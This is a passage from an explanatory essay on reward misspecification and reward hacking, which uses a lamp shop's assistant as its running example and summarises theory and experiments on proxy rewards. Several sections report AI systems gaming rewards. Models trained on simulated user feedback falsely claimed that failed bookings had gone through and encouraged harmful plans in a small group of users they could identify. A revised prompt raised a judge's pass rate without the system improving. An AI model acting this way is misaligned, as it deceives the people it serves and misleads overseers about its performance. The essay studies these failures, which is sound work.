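If "a then b" and "b then a" both earn the highest possible value $M$, their values sum to $2M$. The values of "a then a" and "b then b" must have the same sum, and neither can exceed $M$, so each must equal $M$. Two posts about desk lamps are therefore optimal as well. The owner can't make her two acceptable policies even slightly better than the other two, because the first sum would then be larger than the second.

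Suppose $a$ is a refund and $b$ is a replacement, and the owner will accept either as long as two customers with the same fault get the same treatment. By the same sum, no reward on single replies can require this consistency. Abel and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

Memory solves both problems. If the evening's state includes a record of the morning's post, the owner can give a reward of 1 for an evening post on the other subject. But the number of possible histories grows quickly, from 1,024 for ten replies with two options each to more than a billion for thirty. Someone has to decide which parts of the past to keep, which requires knowing in advance what will matter.

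Another option is to use more than one number as the reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that rewards with several dimensions can pick out any set of acceptable policies, as long as the policies do not involve chance. For example, the owner could count desk-lamp posts and floor-lamp posts separately and require at least one of each. Bowling and colleagues correctly reply that such goals break at least one of their conditions, but that may not matter to an owner who wants one of each.

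These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested whether a reward could express each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and this was more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a known environment or reports that none exists. Finally, they prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. For example, a system that is supposed to keep learning in the shop all year could need one reward in November and another in May.

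### What happens to whatever the reward leaves out

Even when a number can express an owner's goal, she may leave part of the goal out of the reward because she forgets it or can't measure it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. The state of the world has several attributes, and the owner wants more of each, but limited resources prevent her from having more of everything. The reward depends on only some of the attributes, and the system maximizes that reward.

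Suppose the shop's assistant has 12 units of effort to divide between speed, a pleasant tone, and lasting fixes, such as finding out why a lamp keeps arriving cracked. The true value is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit spent on one of them adds less than the last. The reward is the same sum without the term for lasting fixes.

| Speed, tone, lasting fixes | Reward | True value |
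|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

Training on this reward helps at first, because the assistant was neglecting speed and tone. After (4, 4, 4), more training lowers the true value while the reward keeps rising, so an owner who watches only the reward wouldn't notice. At the end, moving one unit of effort back to lasting fixes would add 1.00 to the true value and lose about 0.21 from speed and tone, but the assistant won't move it because the reward would fall.

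Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem generalises this by showing that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible level. The proof is that if any effort remained in a missing attribute, the system could score higher by moving some of it to an attribute in the reward, so it would not yet have settled.

Reaching the lowest level is not always a disaster. If true value were a plain sum of the three amounts, every split of the 12 units would be worth 12, and ignoring lasting fixes would lose no value. In the square-root version the loss is real but limited, since effort can't fall below zero. A second theorem gives two conditions for an unlimited loss: pushing the world far enough in any direction must eventually become impossible or bad, and some missing attribute must be able to sink low enough. Unlike effort on lasting fixes,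 the harm from selling dangerous lamps has no obvious limit.

The assumption that every attribute competes for the same resources may also be wrong. In a real shop, a lasting fix means fewer emails next month, which leaves more time for quick replies. A system trained on speed over a long enough period might then learn to make lasting fixes on its own.

The paper offers two remedies. One is to stop the system from changing anything the reward leaves out. In the example, lasting fixes would stay at 8, and the assistant could only change how it divides the other 4 units between speed and tone. It already divides them optimally, so this remedy is safe but gains nothing. The other is for the person to keep revising the reward so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. At (2, 2, 8), a little extra effort is worth twice as much in speed or tone as in lasting fixes, so a reward for speed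 and tone is right. At (4, 4, 4), all three are worth the same, and the owner should stop or rewrite the reward, even though her goal has not changed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions give steady improvement if the system doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. Without the assumption about waste, the only plan with no risk of loss is to switch the system off immediately. The person also has to see the levels of the missing attributes, so an owner who left lasting fixes out of the reward because she couldn't measure them will not know when she has reached (4, 4, 4).

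### When a simplified reward is safe

Perhaps the owner could find a simpler reward that never misleads. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this idea precise. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions, one of which we can think of as the true objective and the other as the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, among those under consideration, for which

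$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If the proxy and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true value.

The paper's main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and Markov rewards. Under the theorem, if a set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the set of policies are equivalent on it. A set contains an open set if it includes some policy together with every sufficiently small change to that policy's probabilities. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and two rewards are equivalent if they put all the policies in the same order. The set of all policies that choose actions from the current state contains an open set, so every unhackable proxy on it either ranks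 the policies exactly as the true objective does or gives them all the same value. The abstract states the result slightly more loosely, mentioning only the trivial case.

The condition is so strict because it also covers policies that choose at random. Suppose the assistant can reply to a complaint with a fix, an apology or silence, truly worth 10, 4 and 0, and the owner simplifies these values to a proxy of 10, 0 and 0. If the assistant must always give the same kind of reply, the proxy never ranks a worse policy above a better one, although it scores an apology and silence equally. If the assistant can choose at random, it could fix one complaint in ten and ignore the rest. This policy averages 1 on both the true reward and the proxy, so the proxy ranks it above always apologising, which is truly worth 4 but scores 0 on the proxy.

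The result changes when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set containing at least two policies that really behave differently has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. This covers the set of all deterministic policies. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets still contain open sets. A language model draws its words from probabilities that training adjusts by small amounts, so the finite case probably doesn't help the shop much.

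Even in the finite case, a proxy's safety can depend on small details. In the paper's example, a robot chooses which rooms of a house to clean, and the proxy gives 1 for each room. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is unsafe, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (true value 2.5) above cleaning only the kitchen (true value 3). The owner might not know whether the kitchen is worth 2 or 3, and so might not know whether the proxy is safe.

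Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict. It counts every pair of policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order, even if one of them is a policy with a low proxy score and very good results that training would never find. Their example is a dishwashing robot that happens to solve climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a less strict definition, which starts from a base policy, such as the system before training, and requires a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when the policy trained on the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a proxy corrected with feedback is not hackable in this sense.

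The threshold in *Correlated Proxies* gives sensible results in the shop, but they depend on the assistant's starting policy. Training from (2, 2, 8) all the way to (6, 6, 0) lowers true value from 5.66 to 4.90, which is below the threshold. If the assistant had started by spending all its effort on lasting fixes, its initial true value would have been 3.46, and the same final policy would be an improvement.

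Under the strict definition, rewards learned from people's preferences are almost certainly hackable. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. This is good advice for a system that is trained once, but the shop retrains its assistant every night, so the owner would have to validate a new policy every morning.

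### Pay, contracts and unwritten terms

Economists have studied much the same problem in how employers pay workers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers a model to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have good measures of output. In the model, a worker divides attention between several tasks, and pay depends on noisy measures of the results. Higher pay for one task draws attention away from the others. An employer should therefore offer a weaker incentive for a task when the tasks competing with it are harder to measure, and in some cases should offer no incentive at all.

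Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is teachers' pay. Supporters of paying teachers by their students' test scores expected them to work harder, while critics expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the tests covered. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the critics can be right even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly. The paper also recommends putting easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. The lamp shop could follow this by training one system hard on looking up orders, where a program can check the answer, and leaving complaints to a separate system without that incentive.

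Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply these results to AI. They suggest that if a designer can't reward some outcomes that matter, she may do better to reward a measurable outcome less than she could, or not at all. In the shop's example, a weak push towards speed and tone that stopped at (4, 4, 4) would beat a strong one. The comparison with people is imperfect because a teacher on a fixed salary still has reasons to teach well, while a system that gets the same reward whatever it does has nothing to learn from and is only as good as its earlier training made it.

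In their main argument, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare rewards to contracts. Nobody can write a complete contract, which would state what each side must do in every possible situation. People fail to foresee some situations and decide that others aren't worth the cost of drafting terms, and courts can't verify everything. Rewards have gaps for similar reasons, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that mistakes in them are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same argument about language models, where no one could list the right reward for every possible question and answer.

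Contracts between people work fairly well despite their gaps because law and custom fill in the missing terms. Suppose someone pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks round it because she knows that breaking it would be wrong and that she could lose money, the job or her reputation. A robot rewarded only for each box it carries will knock the vase over if that is quicker.

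Adding a rule about vases, or a general penalty for disturbing things, isn't enough, because the worker should perhaps break the vase if the boxes contain medical supplies for badly injured patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose, as a conjecture and a research programme, AI systems that can work out what a community's norms require in a new situation, as a competent worker does. Language models have since been trained on a great deal of text about such situations, which may help. But a model that can identify the norm may not follow it after months of training on a reward that doesn't account for it.

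Some contracts are deliberately incomplete because both sides expect to renegotiate once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to releasing a system with a provisional reward and planning to revise it. They also discuss what economists call selling the firm to the agent. A manager who owns the business bears all the consequences of her decisions, so her tasks don't have to be specified as fully. The AI equivalent is to reward a system partly for overall results, such as whether customers stay and whether newspapers complain. This approach is close to the grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton argue for, and has the same weakness.

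### Learning the objective from people

Perhaps nobody should write down a final reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes a system that treats what the person wants as uncertain and uses her actions as evidence of it. Researchers now usually call this set-up an assistance game.

A person and a robot act in the same world. Both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state $s$, the person's action $a^H$, the robot's action $a^R$ and a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the person wants. She knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and revises these probabilities as it watches her:

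$$P(\theta \mid a^H) \propto P(\theta)\; \pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

Here $\pi^H$ is the person's policy, which gives the probability that she would take this action if $\theta$ were what she wanted. The person doesn't need to be told separately to teach, or the robot to learn, because both gain when the robot better understands what she wants.

In an example from the paper, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1 - \theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers a clear preference and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but a robot that infers that she values the two about equally makes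 50 of each, worth 50, a gain of 4.1.

The best way to act alone is therefore not always the best way to teach. For the same reason, a robot can make serious mistakes if it misjudges the kind of person it is watching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what the robot should conclude from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what she would have done had she wanted something else. If some of the shop's customers click thumbs up out of politeness, the assistant needs to know how often they would have clicked it even if they were dissatisfied.

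The theory makes strong assumptions. In the original version, the person knows exactly what she wants, and it never changes. But the lamp shop's owner may only discover how much she minds slow replies when she sees what faster ones cost. The person and the robot must also start with the same probabilities for $\theta$, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the best pair of policies assuming the two can coordinate perfectly beforehand. They prove that the problem is much easier than general problems in which two agents hold different information, because the robot only needs to track the current state and its beliefs about $\theta$, though the best policies can still be very hard to compute.

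The robot can only learn values of $\theta$ that it considers possible, which brings back the problem of missing attributes. If every possibility it considers is some mixture of speed and tone, no amount of evidence will teach it about lasting fixes. When the owner complains that the same lamp keeps arriving cracked, the assistant may conclude that she wants a more sympathetic tone, and become more confident without getting closer to what she wants.

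The shop's assistant also answers to more than one person. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people with different wishes. The paper notes that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply, and that people may have a reason to mislead the robot. For example, if the assistant gives more to customers who seem more upset, customers have a reason to seem upset. The paper explores whether people stay fairly honest when pretending has a downside for them, but a customer loses very little by writing an angry email.

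*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) relaxes some of these assumptions. It lets what the person wants change from round to round and gives efficient methods by which person and assistant can each learn a policy. The guarantee measures their shortfall against $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best achievable benchmark. The total shortfall grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, or as $\sqrt{T}$ if the two agree on a simple code beforehand. Ignoring constants, the average shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds would be about a tenth without the code and a hundredth with it. The person still has to know what she wants in each round.

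### How much the owner stands to lose

Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. Their theorem shows that a harmful change of policy exists, but training may never reach it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes a system that optimises fully, and the shop's assistant may stop well before that point.

Even when optimisation is complete, the damage can vary widely. Suppose the square root for lasting fixes counts a tenth as much in the owner's true value as those for speed and tone. If the assistant is trained to (6, 6, 0), she then loses about a quarter of one per cent of the best achievable value. She loses 18% if lasting fixes count as much as the other two, and 57% if they count three times as much. The theorem applies in all three cases. She would need measurements to find out which case she is in and how far her assistant's training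 will go, much as researchers track the true reward while training a system on a flawed one.

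## Experiments on training against an imperfect reward

The owner of the lamp shop can't plot her true objective against her reward, because she has no number for the objective. Researchers avoid this problem by treating one trusted score, called the gold score, as the true objective. They train a model to imitate the gold score, use that model's output as the reward, and record both scores as they optimise.

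### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set the pattern for these experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in place of people. They used this model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to predict those labels.

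They then optimised against each proxy with ordinary RL and, separately, with best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without any training of the policy. To compare runs, they measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point, using the same KL divergence that is used as a penalty in training with verifiable rewards. For best-of-n, this divergence depends only on n and is about $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

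Let $d$ be the square root of this divergence. For best-of-n, the gain in the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

Here $a$ sets how fast the answers improve at first, and $b$ sets how fast the proxy's faults offset that improvement. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, the gold score peaks at 2.5 when $d$ is 5. At $d = 10$ it is back to zero, so selection has produced no net improvement, even though the proxy score has risen throughout. For RL the best fit was $d\,(a - b \log d)$, which falls more gently. It returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, compared with twice the distance for best-of-n.

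Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, with no deeper theory behind them. But they settled on the first one when they had seen results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The size of $b$ affects whether best-of-n can reach the peak in practice. With $b$ at 0.1, it would take about 200 billion drafts of every answer. With $b$ at 0.3, the peak is only 0.83 and comes at about 43 drafts, which a shop could easily generate for each email. In the experiments, $b$ shrank steadily as the proxy models got bigger. Training the proxies on more comparisons helped too, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than guessing. A larger policy started from a higher gold score and had less to gain, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller policy's.

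### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is a reply's true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. A reply that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 1 point above average in true quality. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but choosing higher-scoring replies still gives better ones on average. For the gold score to fall, the proxy has to be systematically wrong about the replies that optimisation produces.

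Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because optimisation leads to replies unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if the longer of two ordinary replies was usually better, the proxy may have learned to score longer replies higher. Training then produces replies far longer than any in the proxy's data, and the proxy still gives them higher scores.

One remedy is to pause training periodically, collect fresh comparisons on the new answers, and train a new proxy. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds would add $b\,d \log k$ to the final gold score, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. They deduced this from the RL curve under simplifying assumptions, and the result also depends on having fresh labels as good as the old ones.

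This design can show that optimisation caused a fall in the gold score, because within each comparison the researchers keep the starting model and the proxy the same and vary the amount of optimisation. But it can't show that the gold score is the true objective. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from people's feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained on feedback from the same people would have rated that performance highly, so the proxy and gold scores would have risen together.

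### Later tests of the curve

The pattern has held up in other set-ups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The RL formula also fitted results from these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes over-optimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

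However, an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the true score rise and then fall. A proxy that scores every answer exactly three points too high does no harm, because it ranks the answers correctly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) summarises work on best-of-n and similar methods that found four possible patterns: the true score can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

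How results change with more optimisation depends partly on which answers the proxy misranks. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares proxies that reverse the order of the best answers with ones that reverse the order of the worst. When the proxy was wrong about the best answers, results looked acceptable after a little optimisation and then collapsed. Ranking the good answers correctly was enough to guide RL. If the owner can compare only a few hundred pairs of replies, she should probably spend her time on pairs where both replies are good.

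Gao and colleagues could not find a neat rule for how the amount of data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their model treats the quality of each possible reply as a random draw from a bell curve. The best of $m$ such draws is typically about $\sqrt{2 \log m}$ standard deviations above the average, a number that grows very slowly. With $M$ comparisons, nobody can learn about more than $2M$ replies. So if every reply were a candidate answer to every prompt, the gain could be at most

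$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2M)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Raising $M$ from 600 to 300,000 lifts the limit set by the data from about 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2. That is 500 times the work for 37% more. The formula also implies that $K$ should grow with the logarithm of $M$. A smaller $K$ wastes information, and a larger one invites over-optimisation.

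Experiments by Aouad and colleagues support this slow growth. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score closely fitted the square-root rule, which explained 99% of the variation for their smallest proxy. A plain logarithm fitted that proxy's results almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the conclusion that extra data soon brings little improvement. The researchers only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, without training any policies, and all their labels came from a model.

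### A plateau, and what lies under it

The experiment closest to current practice gives a milder result than Gao's. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small language models by RL with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The proxy score kept rising while the gold score levelled off without falling much. They credit the penalty with limiting the fall, and the gold score dropped somewhat more when they loosened it.

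This fits with earlier work by Gao and colleagues. They ran most of their experiments without a penalty, and when they added one, it acted like stopping training early. The policy ended at an earlier point on the same curve, with a gold score no better than an unpenalized policy had at the same distance from the starting policy.

A plateau still means that the reward gives a false account of progress. Wang and colleagues put the two scores on a common scale and calculated how much of the rise in the proxy the gold score failed to match:

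$$1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold score}}{\text{gain in proxy score}}$$

In one run, this share was 7% after 50 training steps and 39% after 600. Across the four pairings of policy and reward model, it ended between 41% and 66%. An owner who saw only the reward would think her assistant had improved about two to three times as much as it had.

The form of the reward hacking depended on the reward model. Wang and colleagues built one reward model from Alibaba's Qwen and another from Meta's Llama. They trained both on the same pool of comparisons and matched their accuracy, so each picked the better answer in 79.8% of test pairs. They then trained policies against these reward models and asked the policies ordinary factual questions and questions about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist.

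| Policy | Reward model | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about things that do not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before RL) | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (before RL) | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen model tended to give higher scores to confident detail, and the policies trained on it made things up nearly every time. They had mostly done so before RL, so training added only a little. The Llama model gave higher scores to signs of diligence. Policies trained on it mostly stopped answering and instead explained how to look up the answer, which removed much of the fabrication but made them nearly useless for factual questions. An accuracy of 79.8% did not predict which of these behaviours training would produce.

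A flaw in the reward did not always make behaviour worse. Both reward models also failed to penalise answers that went along with a user's mistaken suggestion, but the frequency of such answers hardly changed during training. Wang and colleagues conclude that training reinforces faults that earn extra reward but leaves those that merely go unpunished roughly unchanged.

They also tried audits, in which a random share of answers received the gold score instead of the proxy score, minus a penalty if the proxy score had been much too high. For the same average penalty, frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones. Raising the share of audited answers from 2% to 20%, with penalties a tenth of the size, increased the rate at which independent judges preferred the policy's answers by about 4 percentage points. Rare audits with large penalties were barely better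 than no audits. For the shop, this suggests marking down many replies slightly rather than a few heavily, as long as the checker can tell good replies from bad ones.

### Training on simulated customers

A shop's reward comes from its customers, and an assistant can flatter or deceive them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this by training a model on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In each round, the model held many conversations with users played by another language model, which also rated the replies. Training then made highly rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The starting model had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly every case.

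In one of their four settings, a user asks for help booking something such as a flight, but the booking software returns an error. The user can't see the error and tends to give a thumbs down when told about it. Within a few rounds, the model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk people out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The lamp shop's assistant could similarly learn to tell customers that failed refunds had gone through.

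Every user in that setting could be misled. In another setting, where the model acted as a therapist, Williams and colleagues varied how many users would reward bad advice. Most simulated users gave a thumbs up for sensible advice, while a minority gave one for encouragement to use drugs or steal. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from details about their character. It encouraged their harmful plans and kept giving everyone else sensible advice. The effect remained when the researchers removed hints in the descriptions that these users were gullible.

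This is easy to miss in an average. If the model harms everyone in the 2% and nobody else, the overall rate of harm rises by two percentage points, which is close to the change that chance alone could produce on the owner's 500 test emails. If she read 50 random conversations, she would have a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones. She would need to read about 150 to bring that down to 5%. On public tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% of such users scored the same as it had before training, probably because the tests did not contain the cues that set off the behaviour.

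Williams and colleagues tried two obvious remedies, and both worked poorly. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, the model behaved almost as badly as without them, though it scored better on the public tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training, which often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, this stopped the outright lies, but the assistant then learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to notice.

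All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. They admit that one setting, in which users who follow harmful advice then have a good experience, is unrealistic. So the experiment doesn't measure how many of a shop's customers would reward a false promise. It does show that if such customers exist and can be recognised from their emails, simple training methods can find them, even when they are rare.

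### Written criteria as a reward

A reward may be harder to fool if someone writes down what a good answer must contain. A rubric reward starts from a list of criteria, and a language model checks each answer against them. The usual form is a weighted average,

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. For a complaint about a cracked lampshade, the owner might give a weight of 3 to "explains how to get a refund", 1 to "apologises" and 1 to "names the right lamp". A reply that explains the refund and apologises, but names the wrong lamp, earns 0.8.

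*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion. Rubrics therefore extend the same method to work that has no single right answer, though they can also help where one exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that some researchers have used rubrics in mathematics to penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number. Others got better results by combining checkable problems with rubric-scored questions than by using either alone.

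A rubric is easier to inspect than other proxies, but an assistant can still meet a criterion such as "explains how to get a refund" while giving the wrong explanation. Supporters of rubrics sometimes claim that revising the list during training reduces reward hacking, because the reviser can add a criterion for each new trick. This is plausible and resembles Gao and colleagues' idea of collecting fresh comparisons. The nearest evidence comes from learned reward models and does not test revised rubrics. Earlier research cited by Wang and colleagues found that repeated rounds of preference training reduce over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

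*Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a better rubric can help in judging agents that operate phones and computers by looking at the screen. The system sorts each instruction into one of eight types, such as creating, deleting or sending something, and fetches a prepared list of checks for that type. It then adds up to two checks taken from the instruction itself. For example, when the task was to add text at the top of a note, other methods accepted an attempt that put the text below the existing content, while the extra checks caught the mistake.

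After RL with this reward, an agent completed 23.93% of tasks in a simulated phone environment, compared with 19.70% before. The lower figure comes from another team's paper, so part of the difference may come from differences in how the two teams ran their tests. Training the same agent with three rival reward systems gave scores between 22.22% and 23.08%. If the score covers the 117 tasks that Xiong and colleagues describe, their agent completed 28 and the agent trained with the best rival reward completed 27, so most of the gain comes from using this general kind of reward model, and little from the new rubric. They also built the checks partly from attempts in the same environment, which may have helped. They kept the checks fixed during training, so the experiment doesn't test the claim about revision.

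In a separate test with phone tasks, the verifier marked about 11% of failed attempts as successes. An agent that trains against it for long enough may learn to produce failures that the verifier accepts.

### Searching without the goal

All of these experiments assume that the way to reach a goal is to move towards a good measure of it. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley questioned this by evolving simulated robots in mazes. In one version, they bred each generation from the robots that had finished closest to the exit. In the other, called novelty search, they ignored the exit and bred from the robots that had finished somewhere previous ones had not. Novelty search found the way out far more often in a maze with dead ends near the exit.

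Distance to the exit is a poor guide along the way, even though it gives a perfect score at the right place. A robot in a dead end may be two metres from the exit with a wall in between, while the only open route starts by leading ten metres back. Every robot that sets off along that route scores worse than one that stays put, so selection removes it. Novelty search stops rewarding the dead end once a few robots have been there, so the search moves on. The lamp shop could get stuck in a similar way. If the assistant began asking customers for photos of the damage, ratings might dip for weeks before the shop learned from the photos which supplier packs lamps badly.

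This depends on the maze being small and closed. A floor of 20 by 20 squares has only 400 places to finish, so a search that keeps trying new ones will reach the exit before long. But a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows $10^{60}$ different 20-word sequences, and nearly all of them are new, nonsensical and useless to a customer. Novelty search also requires the designer to decide what counts as different, which takes some knowledge of the goal even though the goal is no longer part of the score. Lehman and Stanley compared where the robots finished, which is closely related to getting out. If they had compared how many times the wheels turned, the robots could have kept producing new results by driving in circles.

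### Breeding agents by benchmark score

A compromise is to select by score but keep the low scorers available. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this with coding agents that rewrite their own software. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues used a benchmark score instead.

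The system starts with one simple agent, a language model with frozen weights together with code that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the record of its own failures, proposes an improvement and writes it into its code. The new version takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code, however low its score.

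After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. It had gained more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and it made several attempts at each problem and chose the best. The archive helped, since a version of the system that always built on its latest agent did worse. In the line that led to the best agent, scores dropped below the parent's at rounds 4 and 56 before rising again. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole family line is.

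Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some of the gap between the two final scores may be chance, since a score on 50 tasks can easily be off by seven points. But picking the highest of many noisy scores also favours agents that scored well by luck, as best-of-n does with answers.

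Most of the improvement was real. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, though the search had never used that test. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the language model used during the search, the evolved agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. The benefit was smaller in the other direction, and the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

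The method assumes that an agent that scores better on coding tasks will also be better at improving itself, which is reasonable here because the improvements are coding tasks. A similar assumption would be much less safe for a shop that let its assistant rewrite its own instructions and kept whichever version an automatic judge scored highest. Wahi reports that in a working product, a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the vocabulary the judge rewarded, while the system became no more precise at identifying defects. Zhang and colleagues warn that when a benchmark leaves out something people care about, such as safety, a loop like theirs could make the problem worse with each generation.

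## Software that learns from its users

Companies that retrain a product on its users' behaviour have logs of what users did, but no gold score to compare with the reward. A few have published enough about their rewards and results for outsiders to judge how well this retraining works.

### When to show a suggestion

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key or carry on typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains the model on these reactions. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so there is plenty of data. The model also has to learn when to show nothing, because wrong suggestions distract people and the code so far is sometimes not enough to predict the next edit.

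In Jain's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 0.25, so a model that maximises the reward shows only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. For a threshold of 40%, the company would use rewards of 0.6 and −0.4 instead. Data on acceptance can't settle where the threshold should be. Setting it at 25% means treating one useful suggestion as worth three distractions.

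Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Without the size adjustment, the model could get ten times as much reward by splitting a ten-line edit into ten one-line suggestions.

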